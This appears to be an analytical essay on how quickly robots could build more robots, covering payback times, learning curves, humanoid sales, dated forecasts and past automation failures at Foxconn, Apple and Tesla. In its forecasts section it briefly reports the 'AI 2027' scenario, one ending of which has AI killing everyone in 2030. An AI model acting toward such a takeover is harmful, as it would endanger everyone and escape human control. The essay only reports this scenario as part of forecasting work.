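The assumed price is realistic. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for $118 million, or about $109,000 each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). But the assumed work rate is unrealistic. *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports that the company said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker. At half a worker's speed,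 a robot that never stopped would do $60,000 of work a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

A deeper problem with using wages is that the calculation assumes the whole price of a robot pays for work that another robot could do. For $100,000, an employer could hire a $40,000-a-year worker for two and a half years, and a robot that does the work of six people would finish the same work in five months. But part of a robot's price pays for materials and the use of factories.

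Forethought allowed for the cost of building factories. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. But doubling the number of robots in a year requires building a second factory within that year, which makes the charge ten times as high. The robot then needs about 1.1 years to earn its own cost and its share of the new factory if the factory accounts for a fifth of the robot's original price, and two years if it accounts for the entire price. Forethought's range of one to two years covers nearly all the cases between these two.

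Forethought then assumed that half the cost of making a robot pays for human thinking, which AI could do almost for free. This brought the estimate back to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. Its final answer is also a little unclear, since the main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year" and the appendix ends with "a few years".

### From payback time to doubling time

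Both methods give a payback time, which Forethought treats as the doubling time. The two are equal if an owner saves until it can buy a complete copy of everything it has. But if each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, it helps build the rest, so the stock doubles sooner. With a payback time of *P* years, the stock then grows at a rate of 1/*P* per year and doubles in *P* × ln 2, or about 0.69 *P*, years. A two-year payback gives a doubling time of about 17 months, and a five-month payback gives about three and a half months.

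Doubling takes longer because new factories take time to build, and the money spent on them produces nothing until they are finished. Machines also wear out, so some of the output only replaces those lost. The table shows the doubling time if every new machine takes a year to start work, and then if machines also last three years on average.

| Payback time | Immediate reinvestment | One-year delay | One-year delay and three-year life |
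|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 2 years | 17 months | 2 years | 6 years |

When the payback time is two years, a one-year delay roughly cancels the benefit of reinvestment, so Forethought's shortcut causes little error. Wear matters much more, because with a payback time of three years and a working life of three years, the stock would never grow. A three-year life is too pessimistic for buildings, which last for decades, but it may not be for robots.

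### Why chip factories are not average

The American figures cover all manufacturing. Chemicals, including medicines, account for 27% of the capital, while computers and electronics account for 13% and machinery for 6%. The total also includes software and research, so the buildings and machines alone would have a shorter payback time. But the total leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, which would have to double too. If these supplied a fifth of the total value and needed $6 of capital for every dollar of value they added per year, the average payback time would rise from 2 years to 2.8.

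Chip production would double more slowly than the average because payback time leaves out the time it takes to build a fab. With a two-year payback and the two years or so that even TSMC needs to build a fab, the doubling time is about two and a half years. That assumes the fab reaches a good yield immediately and ASML can deliver twice as many scanners with each doubling. At that rate, robots could not keep doubling every year unless chips were diverted from other products or each robot used fewer.

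Forethought doubts that shortages of materials would stop growth, because past shortages never capped economic growth for long. People found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. When Forethought also published the note on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader replied that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed. Forethought's examples also come from economies that grew by a few per cent a year. If industry doubled in a year, miners would have to double their capacity in that year too. Any part that robots couldn't make, such as the imported electronics in the lunar factory designs, would also slow growth.

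Energy also limits how fast robot factories could multiply. Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy to make more panels, which takes roughly a year with present technology. Someone else replied that better panels could need much less time, since some plants double in a day or two using sunlight. That is a fair point about what is physically possible, but the first generation of robot factories would have to use existing panels.

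### Learning curves

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve or experience curve. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same stock of robots and factories can double in half the time.

How much this matters depends on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. Forethought's range is one to five. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the number of robots would grow a thousandfold in these times:

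| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

In the bottom row, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours, which is far too fast for any industry that needs chips, because an advanced wafer spends months in a fab. Forethought's own most aggressive calculation, which continues until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, ends with a doubling time of less than a second. Forethought doesn't take this literally and suggests a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, based partly on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

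The data behind the range are weak, as Forethought acknowledges. Its only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data. Figures for the chemical industry run from one doubling to ten. The figures for the whole economy (3) and for computer chips (0.2) are based on cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so they can't be compared directly with the others. One reader thought the chip figure should be about two doublings, because chips are usually estimated to get 20 to 30% cheaper each time production doubles.

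Learning also lowers costs fastest for new products. Manufacturers have made so few humanoids that they can double the total several times within a few years. Doubling the total takes far longer for steel, motors and machine tools, which they have made for over a century. If half the cost of expansion came from things that never got cheaper, the total cost could never fall by more than half, so growth could at most double in speed however cheap robots became. Forethought notes this caveat but leaves it out of its calculation.

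### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, made a separate estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that depends less on robots building robots. He started from 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumed that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, roughly as it has for solar panels. Ten doublings would then raise output a thousandfold and cut the price to about $10,000. Because a humanoid contains far less material than a car, he thought it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remained hard to make.

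At $10,000, a robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd added a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the hourly cost, and about 3 cents an hour for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expected this cost to become negligible within six years. He argued that if robots could do people's jobs for under a dollar an hour, demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

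To see whether industry could meet that demand, Todd compared the weights of cars and robots. The cars made worldwide each year weigh about 135 billion kilograms. If converted plants could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million. He thought this might take less than five years but could also take much longer. Shulman reached about the same number from the same industry, so the two estimates are not independent evidence.

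Suppliers matter more than the final factory, as one of Todd's readers pointed out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's output of precision gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every gearbox went into a humanoid. The reader also argued that robots have more in common with surgical robots and chip-making equipment than with cars, since they need many small, precise joints and careful calibration, and thought that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader probably overstated the difficulty. Epoch AI points out that makers of robot gears work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need cleanrooms.

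Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year. The fastest growth in Epoch AI's wartime examples was less than half that. American production of synthetic rubber multiplied by 4.65 a year during the Second World War, and tank production by 4.47. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that superintelligent AI could reach a billion robots a year within about a year. No industry in Epoch AI's comparison grew nearly that fast, but none was managed by superintelligent AI.

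Epoch AI estimated how many humanoids could be built if demand surged at the end of 2027 and people still ran the factories. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If output then grew as fast as rubber production did in wartime, it would rise from 10 million to about 216 million in two more years. Todd's billion therefore looks too high for five years with people running the factories, but not by a factor of thousands. Robots that help to build factories and parts could shorten the time, though Epoch AI expects that to matter only after the first few waves of production.

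### Robot factories in Liuzhou and Foshan

Two new factories in China have attracted headlines about robots making robots. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou can produce 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* (September 2026). UBTECH's own humanoids unload materials there. Khaama Press reports that other mobile robots carry materials and finished parts, and that company officials say some robots also pick up and install small components. Neither report gives the share of assembly work that robots do.

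Like Foxconn's one tray a minute, this is the time between finished units. Testing alone takes about four hours per robot, so at full speed 24 robots would be under test at any moment. Going by the annual figure, the line runs only about 1,700 hours a year, roughly a single shift.

In Foshan, a line built for Leju Robotics can make a humanoid every 30 minutes and more than 10,000 a year, with 92% of its key processes automated, according to People's Daily's *Automated humanoids production line in place*. Leju's pilot line in Shenzhen, which makes a smaller model for research and teaching, takes two hours per robot, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026).

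Engineers in Foshan still adjust the workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into their test frames, according to *The robot factory in Foshan*, an industry blog post (Wolfenstein, 2026). Wolfenstein counts 24 assembly processes. If the 92% refers to these, machines do 22 of them and people do the other two. Wiring is probably one of those two, which would fit the trouble robots had with cables in the GB300 trial.

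Even complete automation of these plants would do little to shorten the doubling time, because final assembly takes so little labour. Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers could build 10 million humanoids a year, or 83 to 250 robots per worker. At 2,000 working hours a year, each robot would take 8 to 24 hours of their labour. Most of the work is in making the motors, gears, batteries and chips, and the machines that produce them. If final assembly were a fifth of all the labour in a robot and machines did 92% of that assembly, the same number of people could make only about 23% more robots.

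Parts factories are therefore better evidence of progress towards robots that multiply. Wolfenstein mentions an automated line in Shanghai that can make 100,000 robot joints a year. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, usually one per joint, so the line could supply 2,500 to 5,000 robots a year. MERICS reports an arrangement closer to a loop in which robots help make parts for more robots. The American chip maker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its plants, and UBTECH is putting Texas Instruments components into its robots. So far these are pilots, and people still run the chip plants.

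### Capacity, sales and working life

Robot makers are selling far fewer robots than their factories could make. Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"* reports that UBTECH had capacity for more than 6,000 of its Walker S robots a year by the end of 2025. But the company sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That was up from 45 a year earlier, but slightly below the about 1,034 it must have sold in the second half of 2025. The recent fall may only reflect orders bunching at the end of the year, but UBTECH will need much higher sales to use the Liuzhou plant's full capacity.

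Worldwide sales are growing much faster:

| Source | First half of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) | about 19,100 | 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |

According to TechNode, shipments were 3.7 times those of a year earlier, which means they doubled in a little over six months. That is faster than Forethought's estimate for robots that build themselves, but this growth comes from investors paying people to build more robots from parts that other industries already make in large quantities. TechNode also cites a forecast of 500,000 robots a year by 2030, which would slow the doubling time to about 16 months.

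The top five companies in Counterpoint's ranking had 86% of the market. AgiBot and Unitree had about 74%, which left about 12% for the other three, so Leju, in fifth place, can't have shipped more than about 900 robots in the half-year. The Foshan line opened only at the end of March and may still have been starting up, but at full capacity it would have made about 2,500 by the end of June.

Buyers are increasingly putting humanoids to work. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments, up from about half. But the robots don't yet work very well. UBTECH says its robots succeed 75% of the time in laboratory tests of loading and unloading materials, which is simpler than most of the work of making a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, because a stopped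 production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Agility Robotics has reached that reliability in some specific uses, but not with a robot that does many different jobs.

Makers have published almost nothing about how long humanoids last or how much repair they need in regular factory work. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years and that its yearly maintenance costs a third of its purchase price. These assumptions greatly affect whether today's robots would repay their price. A $100,000 robot that did $60,000 of work a year and needed $33,000 of maintenance would take 3.7 years to repay its price, so it would wear out before then. If it reached 80% of a person's productivity, which UBTECH hopes to achieve by 2027, it would repay its price in 19 months.

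Even for fully capable robots, working life could affect the growth rate as much as any other factor in Forethought's calculation. With a two-year payback period and a one-year delay, robots that lasted ten years would double in number about every two and a half years, compared with every six years for robots that lasted three years.

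## Dated forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Doubling times matter only once robots can do the work, and forecasts of when they will range from the late 2020s to the next century. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things, from a robot that can build a model car to the automation of every human occupation.

### Surveys, markets and scenarios

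Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question about when the first "general AI system" will arrive. To qualify, a system must do well in written exams, solve programming problems and pass as human in a two-hour conversation. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions, using any suitable robot arms. In July 2026 the median forecast was November 2030. A question with easier tests and no model car had a median of September 2027, so the users allow about three more years for the robot and the harder tests together. Assembling one kit of rigid parts once is far easier than factory work.

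PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn questioned 2,778 people who had presented work at leading conferences. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although the two answers should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Respondents expected machines to be able to do most of the tasks on a separate list within ten years, but thought it would take longer before a robot could install the wiring in a new house.

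The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AI but not robots. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

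*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors in April 2025, describes much faster progress. AI companies buy and convert car factories, and production of new robots is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030 and keeps growing, so it must be self-sufficient by then. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario roughly their most likely path, but their median dates are later.

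In the scenario, the robots come after AI research is automated because, Daniel Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast, AI companies plan to automate their research first so that they can go faster. An AI that can replace human programmers arrives in early 2027 in the scenario. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his own median forecast for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the robots were delayed by as much as the AI programmer, production would reach a million robots a month in late 2029. Manufacturers expect to ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026, so production would have to grow about 200-fold in three years, although the scenario's total also includes vehicles and factory equipment.

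Companies have set some of the earliest dates. Brooks (2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*) mentions the head of a humanoid maker who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots.

The table puts the main forecasts in order of date.

| Who | When made | Milestone | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | A million new robots a month | Mid-2028 | Scenario |
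| Samsung and SK hynix | Current in 2026 | "Autonomous" chip factories | By 2030 | Company targets |
| A humanoid maker, quoted by Brooks | By the end of 2025 | Humanoids in 10% of American homes | By 2030 | Company target |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AI that passes several tests and builds a model car | November 2030 | Median of users' forecasts |
| Chip-industry staff, in 아시아경제 | Summer 2025 | Automated preventive maintenance in fabs | Average of 8.23 years, so late 2033 | Survey of 79 people |
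| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Production parity, plus the ability to win wars | Late 2034 | Judgement, based on AI progress |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 | Judgement, based on AI progress |
| Brooks | 2018, still open | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Judgement, based on a career in robotics |
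| AI researchers, in PYMNTS | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 | Survey of 2,778 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if this century | Expert panel |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years | Judgement, based on delivery robots and self-driving cars |
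| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 | Survey |

### Different milestones or real disagreement

Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecasts of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. The effect was more extreme in the researchers' survey, where asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years. That difference is most of the range in the table, and it probably has more to do with how people answer surveys than with robots.

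Definitions account for much less of the difference between Cotra and Lee. Both forecast the same milestone, as Cotra had defined it, but their medians are 40 years apart. Cotra's own forecasts for two different milestones, production parity and self-sufficiency, differ by only about four years.

People who work on chip factories also disagree with Cotra, though they were answering a narrower question. Her median date for production parity across the entire chain is mid-2032, and their average date for automated preventive maintenance is more than a year later. Robots can hardly run the chain before they can do scheduled maintenance in fabs, so one of these dates is probably wrong. Her self-sufficiency date is easier to reconcile with the survey, but it would leave only two or three years to automate repairs, scanner assembly and everything else.

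The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are more sceptical about AI's abilities than Lee is, since his doubts are mostly about robot bodies. The typical expert doesn't expect AI to master even office work until around 2050. If the experts are right, Cotra's argument fails at its first step, whether or not robots' hands are good enough.

Cotra also gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. It clearly won't happen, but she never thought it likely. A steady 2.5% a year would add up to only 22% over ten years, so her forecast depends on the yearly chance rising steeply. She therefore puts most of her probability on years we have no evidence about yet.

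These forecasts take little account of politics. Greenblatt's includes ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out the possibility that governments will act aggressively to slow AI down.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he kept his forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, with "I hope!" after the second date. He had also predicted in 2025 that beyond 2036 the dexterity of robots in regular use would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands. Both forecasts can be right only if robot hands improve a great deal in the late 2030s, or if hands dexterous enough to sell widely can still be far worse than ours.

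Brooks thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. But most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so they can fail only if it happens early, and they count as correct even if it never happens. He has done less well when he also gave a latest date. He expected space companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't. He was right, however, that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027.

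Some of Brooks's scores also depend on what counts as automation. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and he still lists the prediction as open. Many Waymo passengers would say it has already failed. Brooks argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised, because its cars still need people to help them. Forecasts about factories without people could easily lead to similar disputes.

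Brooks admits that the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, so total launches grew about 38% a year. He calls that a very high rate to sustain for any complex technology. At that rate, yearly humanoid production would take almost nine years to grow from 60,000 to a million. Humanoid shipments are currently growing much faster, but from a tiny base.

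### Moravec's robots of 2010

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He also predicted that by 2040 a robot would match a person intellectually.

Like Cotra, Moravec thought that robots' bodies were already good enough and that they mainly lacked brains. He estimated how much computing they needed by starting with the human retina, whose image-processing tissue weighs about 0.02 grams. Doing the same work in software took about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that tissue, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. Matching a lizard's brain would take only 20 billion, which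 the computers of 2010 could almost supply.

The robots Moravec forecast didn't arrive on time. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a person-sized robot that could fold towels it had never seen. It folded all 50 in their test, but took about 25 minutes for each. Moravec's forecast for vacuuming was more accurate. He described a small cleaner that would map a home, remember where to recharge and empty its own dust, and such machines are now common. According to Brooks, one of the companies he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. They are low discs with no arms, and they succeeded by not attempting most of what Moravec expected a household robot to do.

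Moravec's forecast for computers was much better than his forecast for robots. A single AI processor now performs far more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, although these aren't exactly the instructions he was counting. He wrote that if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once computers matched the whole brain, his assumption that more computing power would be enough was wrong. Computers have reached that point, and robots still can't reliably plug in a cable. This doesn't refute Cotra, who expects better learning methods as well as more computing. But Moravec also assumed that robots were held back by their brains and not their bodies, and his forecast was far too early.

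Moravec also explained why earlier mobile robots had failed commercially. Industrial customers wanted them, but lost interest when they found that every change of route required an expensive specialist. They also rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down stairs. Moravec concluded that a robot had to run for at least six months without needing attention. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide in 2008. In 2025, Amazon alone passed a million robots in its warehouses. Most of them carry goods around buildings that Amazon laid out for them, and many have followed markers on the floor in areas closed to people.

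### A million robots at Foxconn

In July 2011, Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, said the company would have a million robots within three years. At the time it had about 10,000 robots and roughly a million workers. Factories worldwide had about 1.1 million industrial robots, so his plan would have nearly doubled the total.

Foxconn had about 40,000 robots in 2016. In 2019, five years after the deadline, it reportedly had around 100,000, a tenth of its target. It built many of them itself. The robots were useful for spraying, welding, polishing and moving parts, but they weren't precise or adaptable enough for much of the final assembly of phones.

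Cost and product changes probably mattered as much as dexterity. Suppose a robot cost $25,000 and replaced two workers, one on each shift, who each earned $4,800 a year. It would pay for itself in 2.6 years. But phone makers change their models every year. If each change cost $5,000 in new grippers and programming, the robot would take 5.4 years to pay for itself, and a company could reasonably decide to keep hiring.

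Foxconn did much better where the work suited machines. By 2019, the number of workers at a highly automated Foxconn operation in Shenzhen had fallen by 88%, from 318 to 38. Gou was right that robots would take over a large amount of electronics manufacturing, but he was badly wrong about how quickly and how widely.

### Apple and the small screws

Apple set up a robotics laboratory in California in 2012 to automate product assembly and closed it about six years later. Its most ambitious attempt was a production line for the 12-inch MacBook laptop. According to people familiar with the project, the conveyor moved erratically and machines broke down. A robot that fastened the keyboard with 88 tiny screws kept failing, so people had to redo much of its work. The problems reportedly delayed the laptop by about six months, to the spring of 2015.

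If a robot drives each screw correctly 99.9% of the time, about one keyboard in 12 will have at least one bad screw. Phones were similarly difficult to assemble, because a robot had to line up a screw it could barely see, judge how hard to turn it, and apply glue with very little margin for error. Apple's frequent redesigns made these problems of dexterity and reliability worse, since engineers had little time to perfect a production line before the next model arrived.

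Robots did well at testing Apple's devices and at taking them apart. Daisy, a recycling robot that Apple introduced in 2018, can dismantle up to 200 iPhones an hour. It can punch out the screws instead of undoing them. Apple hasn't given up on automating assembly. After unrest at Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou in late 2022, Apple reportedly told managers to halve the number of workers on final assembly lines within a few years.

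### Tesla's Model 3 line

Car makers have long used robots for nearly all welding and painting, but people still fit most of the wires, seals, seats and trim. Tesla tried to automate much more of this work for its Model 3. In July 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected to be making 20,000 of the cars a month by December. Tesla made about 2,400 in the last quarter of that year. It reached 5,000 a week, roughly the rate Musk had forecast, at the end of June 2018.

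By then Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyors, brought in more people and set up an extra assembly line under a large tent. Musk called excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". In one case, robots repeatedly failed to pick up soft fibreglass mats and place them on the battery. Tesla tested the car without the mats, found they made no difference, and dropped them.

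The robots weren't dexterous enough to handle the mats, so Tesla changed the design. The conveyors weren't reliable enough, because one stoppage could hold up everything behind it. Tesla had also tried to introduce a new car and a new way of making it at once, so its engineers couldn't rely on either. The delay lasted six months. Tesla later automated more successfully by simplifying the car. On the Model Y, it replaced about 70 parts of the rear body with one or two large castings. This supports Drexler's advice to redesign the product first.

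### Lights-out plants

For decades, some factories have run with nobody on the floor. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has done so near Mount Fuji since 2001. Its robots built about 50 new robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc controlled the design of both the product and the machines that made it, and its products changed slowly.

But people still came back to Fanuc's factory after 30 days, and the company bought chips and other parts from elsewhere. It still employs about 10,000 people. Twenty-five years of robots making robots hasn't led to anything like the growth Forethought describes, because the machines did only part of the work and customers wanted only so many robots.

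In 2012, a Philips plant at Drachten in the Netherlands used 128 robot arms to make electric shavers. One arm bent two connector wires and slid them into holes almost too small to see. The plant needed several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a similar plant in China. Programmed robots could therefore do delicate work such as inserting wires long before learned control, provided the wires were always alike and Philips sold enough shavers to pay for the engineering.

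Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can run around the clock without workers on the floor. The plant has 11 lines and can make 10 million phones a year, or one every 35 seconds on each line. Many of the robots that Foxconn and Apple tried in the 2010s failed at making phones, so this looks like real progress. However, Xiaomi claims full automation only for "key processes", so people may do the rest. The plant's capacity is also only about 6% of Xiaomi's annual phone sales.

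### Does the record apply to robots that learn?

Learned control should help most when products change. Moravec's customers had to call in a specialist for each new route, and Foxconn had to reprogram its robots for each new phone. In the ENPIRE study, by contrast, AI agents took about 40 minutes to teach robots to insert pins. If preparing a robot for a new phone cost $500 instead of $5,000, the Foxconn robot in the example above would pay for itself in 2.7 years instead of 5.4. Many jobs that weren't worth automating in 2011 could become profitable to automate without improving the robot's body.

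Reliability is less likely to improve so quickly. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software, which also relies on learning, was handling 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict from past progress when it would reach 99.99%, which means a hundredth as many failures. The GB300 robots, which succeeded on 90 to 95% of connectors, are at an earlier stage than Waymo was then. But a factory is simpler than a city street, and a robot can stop safely when it is unsure.

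Progress on robot hands since 2018 has been mixed. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, both in laboratories and in regular use. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot only needs to choose where to press. Jointed hands have improved very slowly, and Brooks says learning methods haven't sped this up. He expects more success from specialized grippers than from copies of the human hand.

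Brooks also argues in his essay on time scales that a well-engineered product, even software, typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies take more than 50 years to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about AI, and his own example of Linux shows how much the length of a cycle depends on where the count starts. Linux began in 1991, and graduate students everywhere had heard of it within five years, but he dates its full acceptance to 2012.

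Recent forecasts of AI software have instead underestimated progress. Greenblatt expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check. He now thinks the figure is around 20 times, and he has moved his forecast dates earlier. In the surveys of AI researchers, the date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

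Both histories are relevant to robots that learn. If the remaining problems are mostly in software, people who now expect a long wait may be as surprised as Greenblatt was. If they are mostly worn gears, jammed parts and the cost of the last few workers, Foxconn and Tesla are better guides. Counting only the famous cases would make robots look worse than they have been, because those cases are famous largely for failing publicly, while machines that place components on boards or weld car bodies succeeded with far less attention.

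### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Waiting for the forecast dates would be a slow way to find out whether Cotra or Lee is right. Suppose someone gives each forecast a 50% chance of being the better one, and takes Lee's probability of self-sufficient AI by 2036 to be 3%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability that Cotra's forecast was better falls only to about 34%. When Clara Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would look for in the next two or three years, they largely agreed on what to measure.

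| Indicator | Where it stands | What would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids | 50,000 to 60,000 expected in 2026 | Factories ordering more after long use |
| Cost | About $109,000 for a full-size UBTECH robot in 2025 | Cost per hour of useful work, including repairs |
| Repairability | Makers publish almost nothing | Hours between breakdowns and labour per repair |
| Hands | No agreed measure | One set of tasks, repeated every year |
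| Share of tasks automated | Figures for a few production lines | A map of the whole chain |
| People the chain needs | Cotra's guess of tens of millions | A count, repeated every year |

Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve and another of how many humanoids companies make. The first is much harder to draw, because someone would have to choose tasks that matter in factories, such as fitting a seal or joining a cable, and record speed, failures and how long the hand lasts. Otherwise robot makers can keep choosing whichever demonstrations suit them.

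If specialised machines took over more and more of the production chain while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would see a sign that people were still essential. Counting only humanoids would therefore leave out the machines they disagree about. Epoch AI's separate production estimates for humanoids, robot arms, and wheeled, four-legged and flying robots are useful, but the number of people still working beside each kind of robot would be even more useful.

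That makes the last indicator in the table the most direct test. If AI depends on 30 million people today, reaching 1,000 by the end of 2036 would take about 15 halvings, or one every eight months. At that pace, the number would fall to about 1.4 million by the end of 2029. The decline needn't be steady, since Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many jobs at around the same time. But if a careful count in 2029 still showed tens of millions, those robots would have only seven years to take over nearly all of that work.
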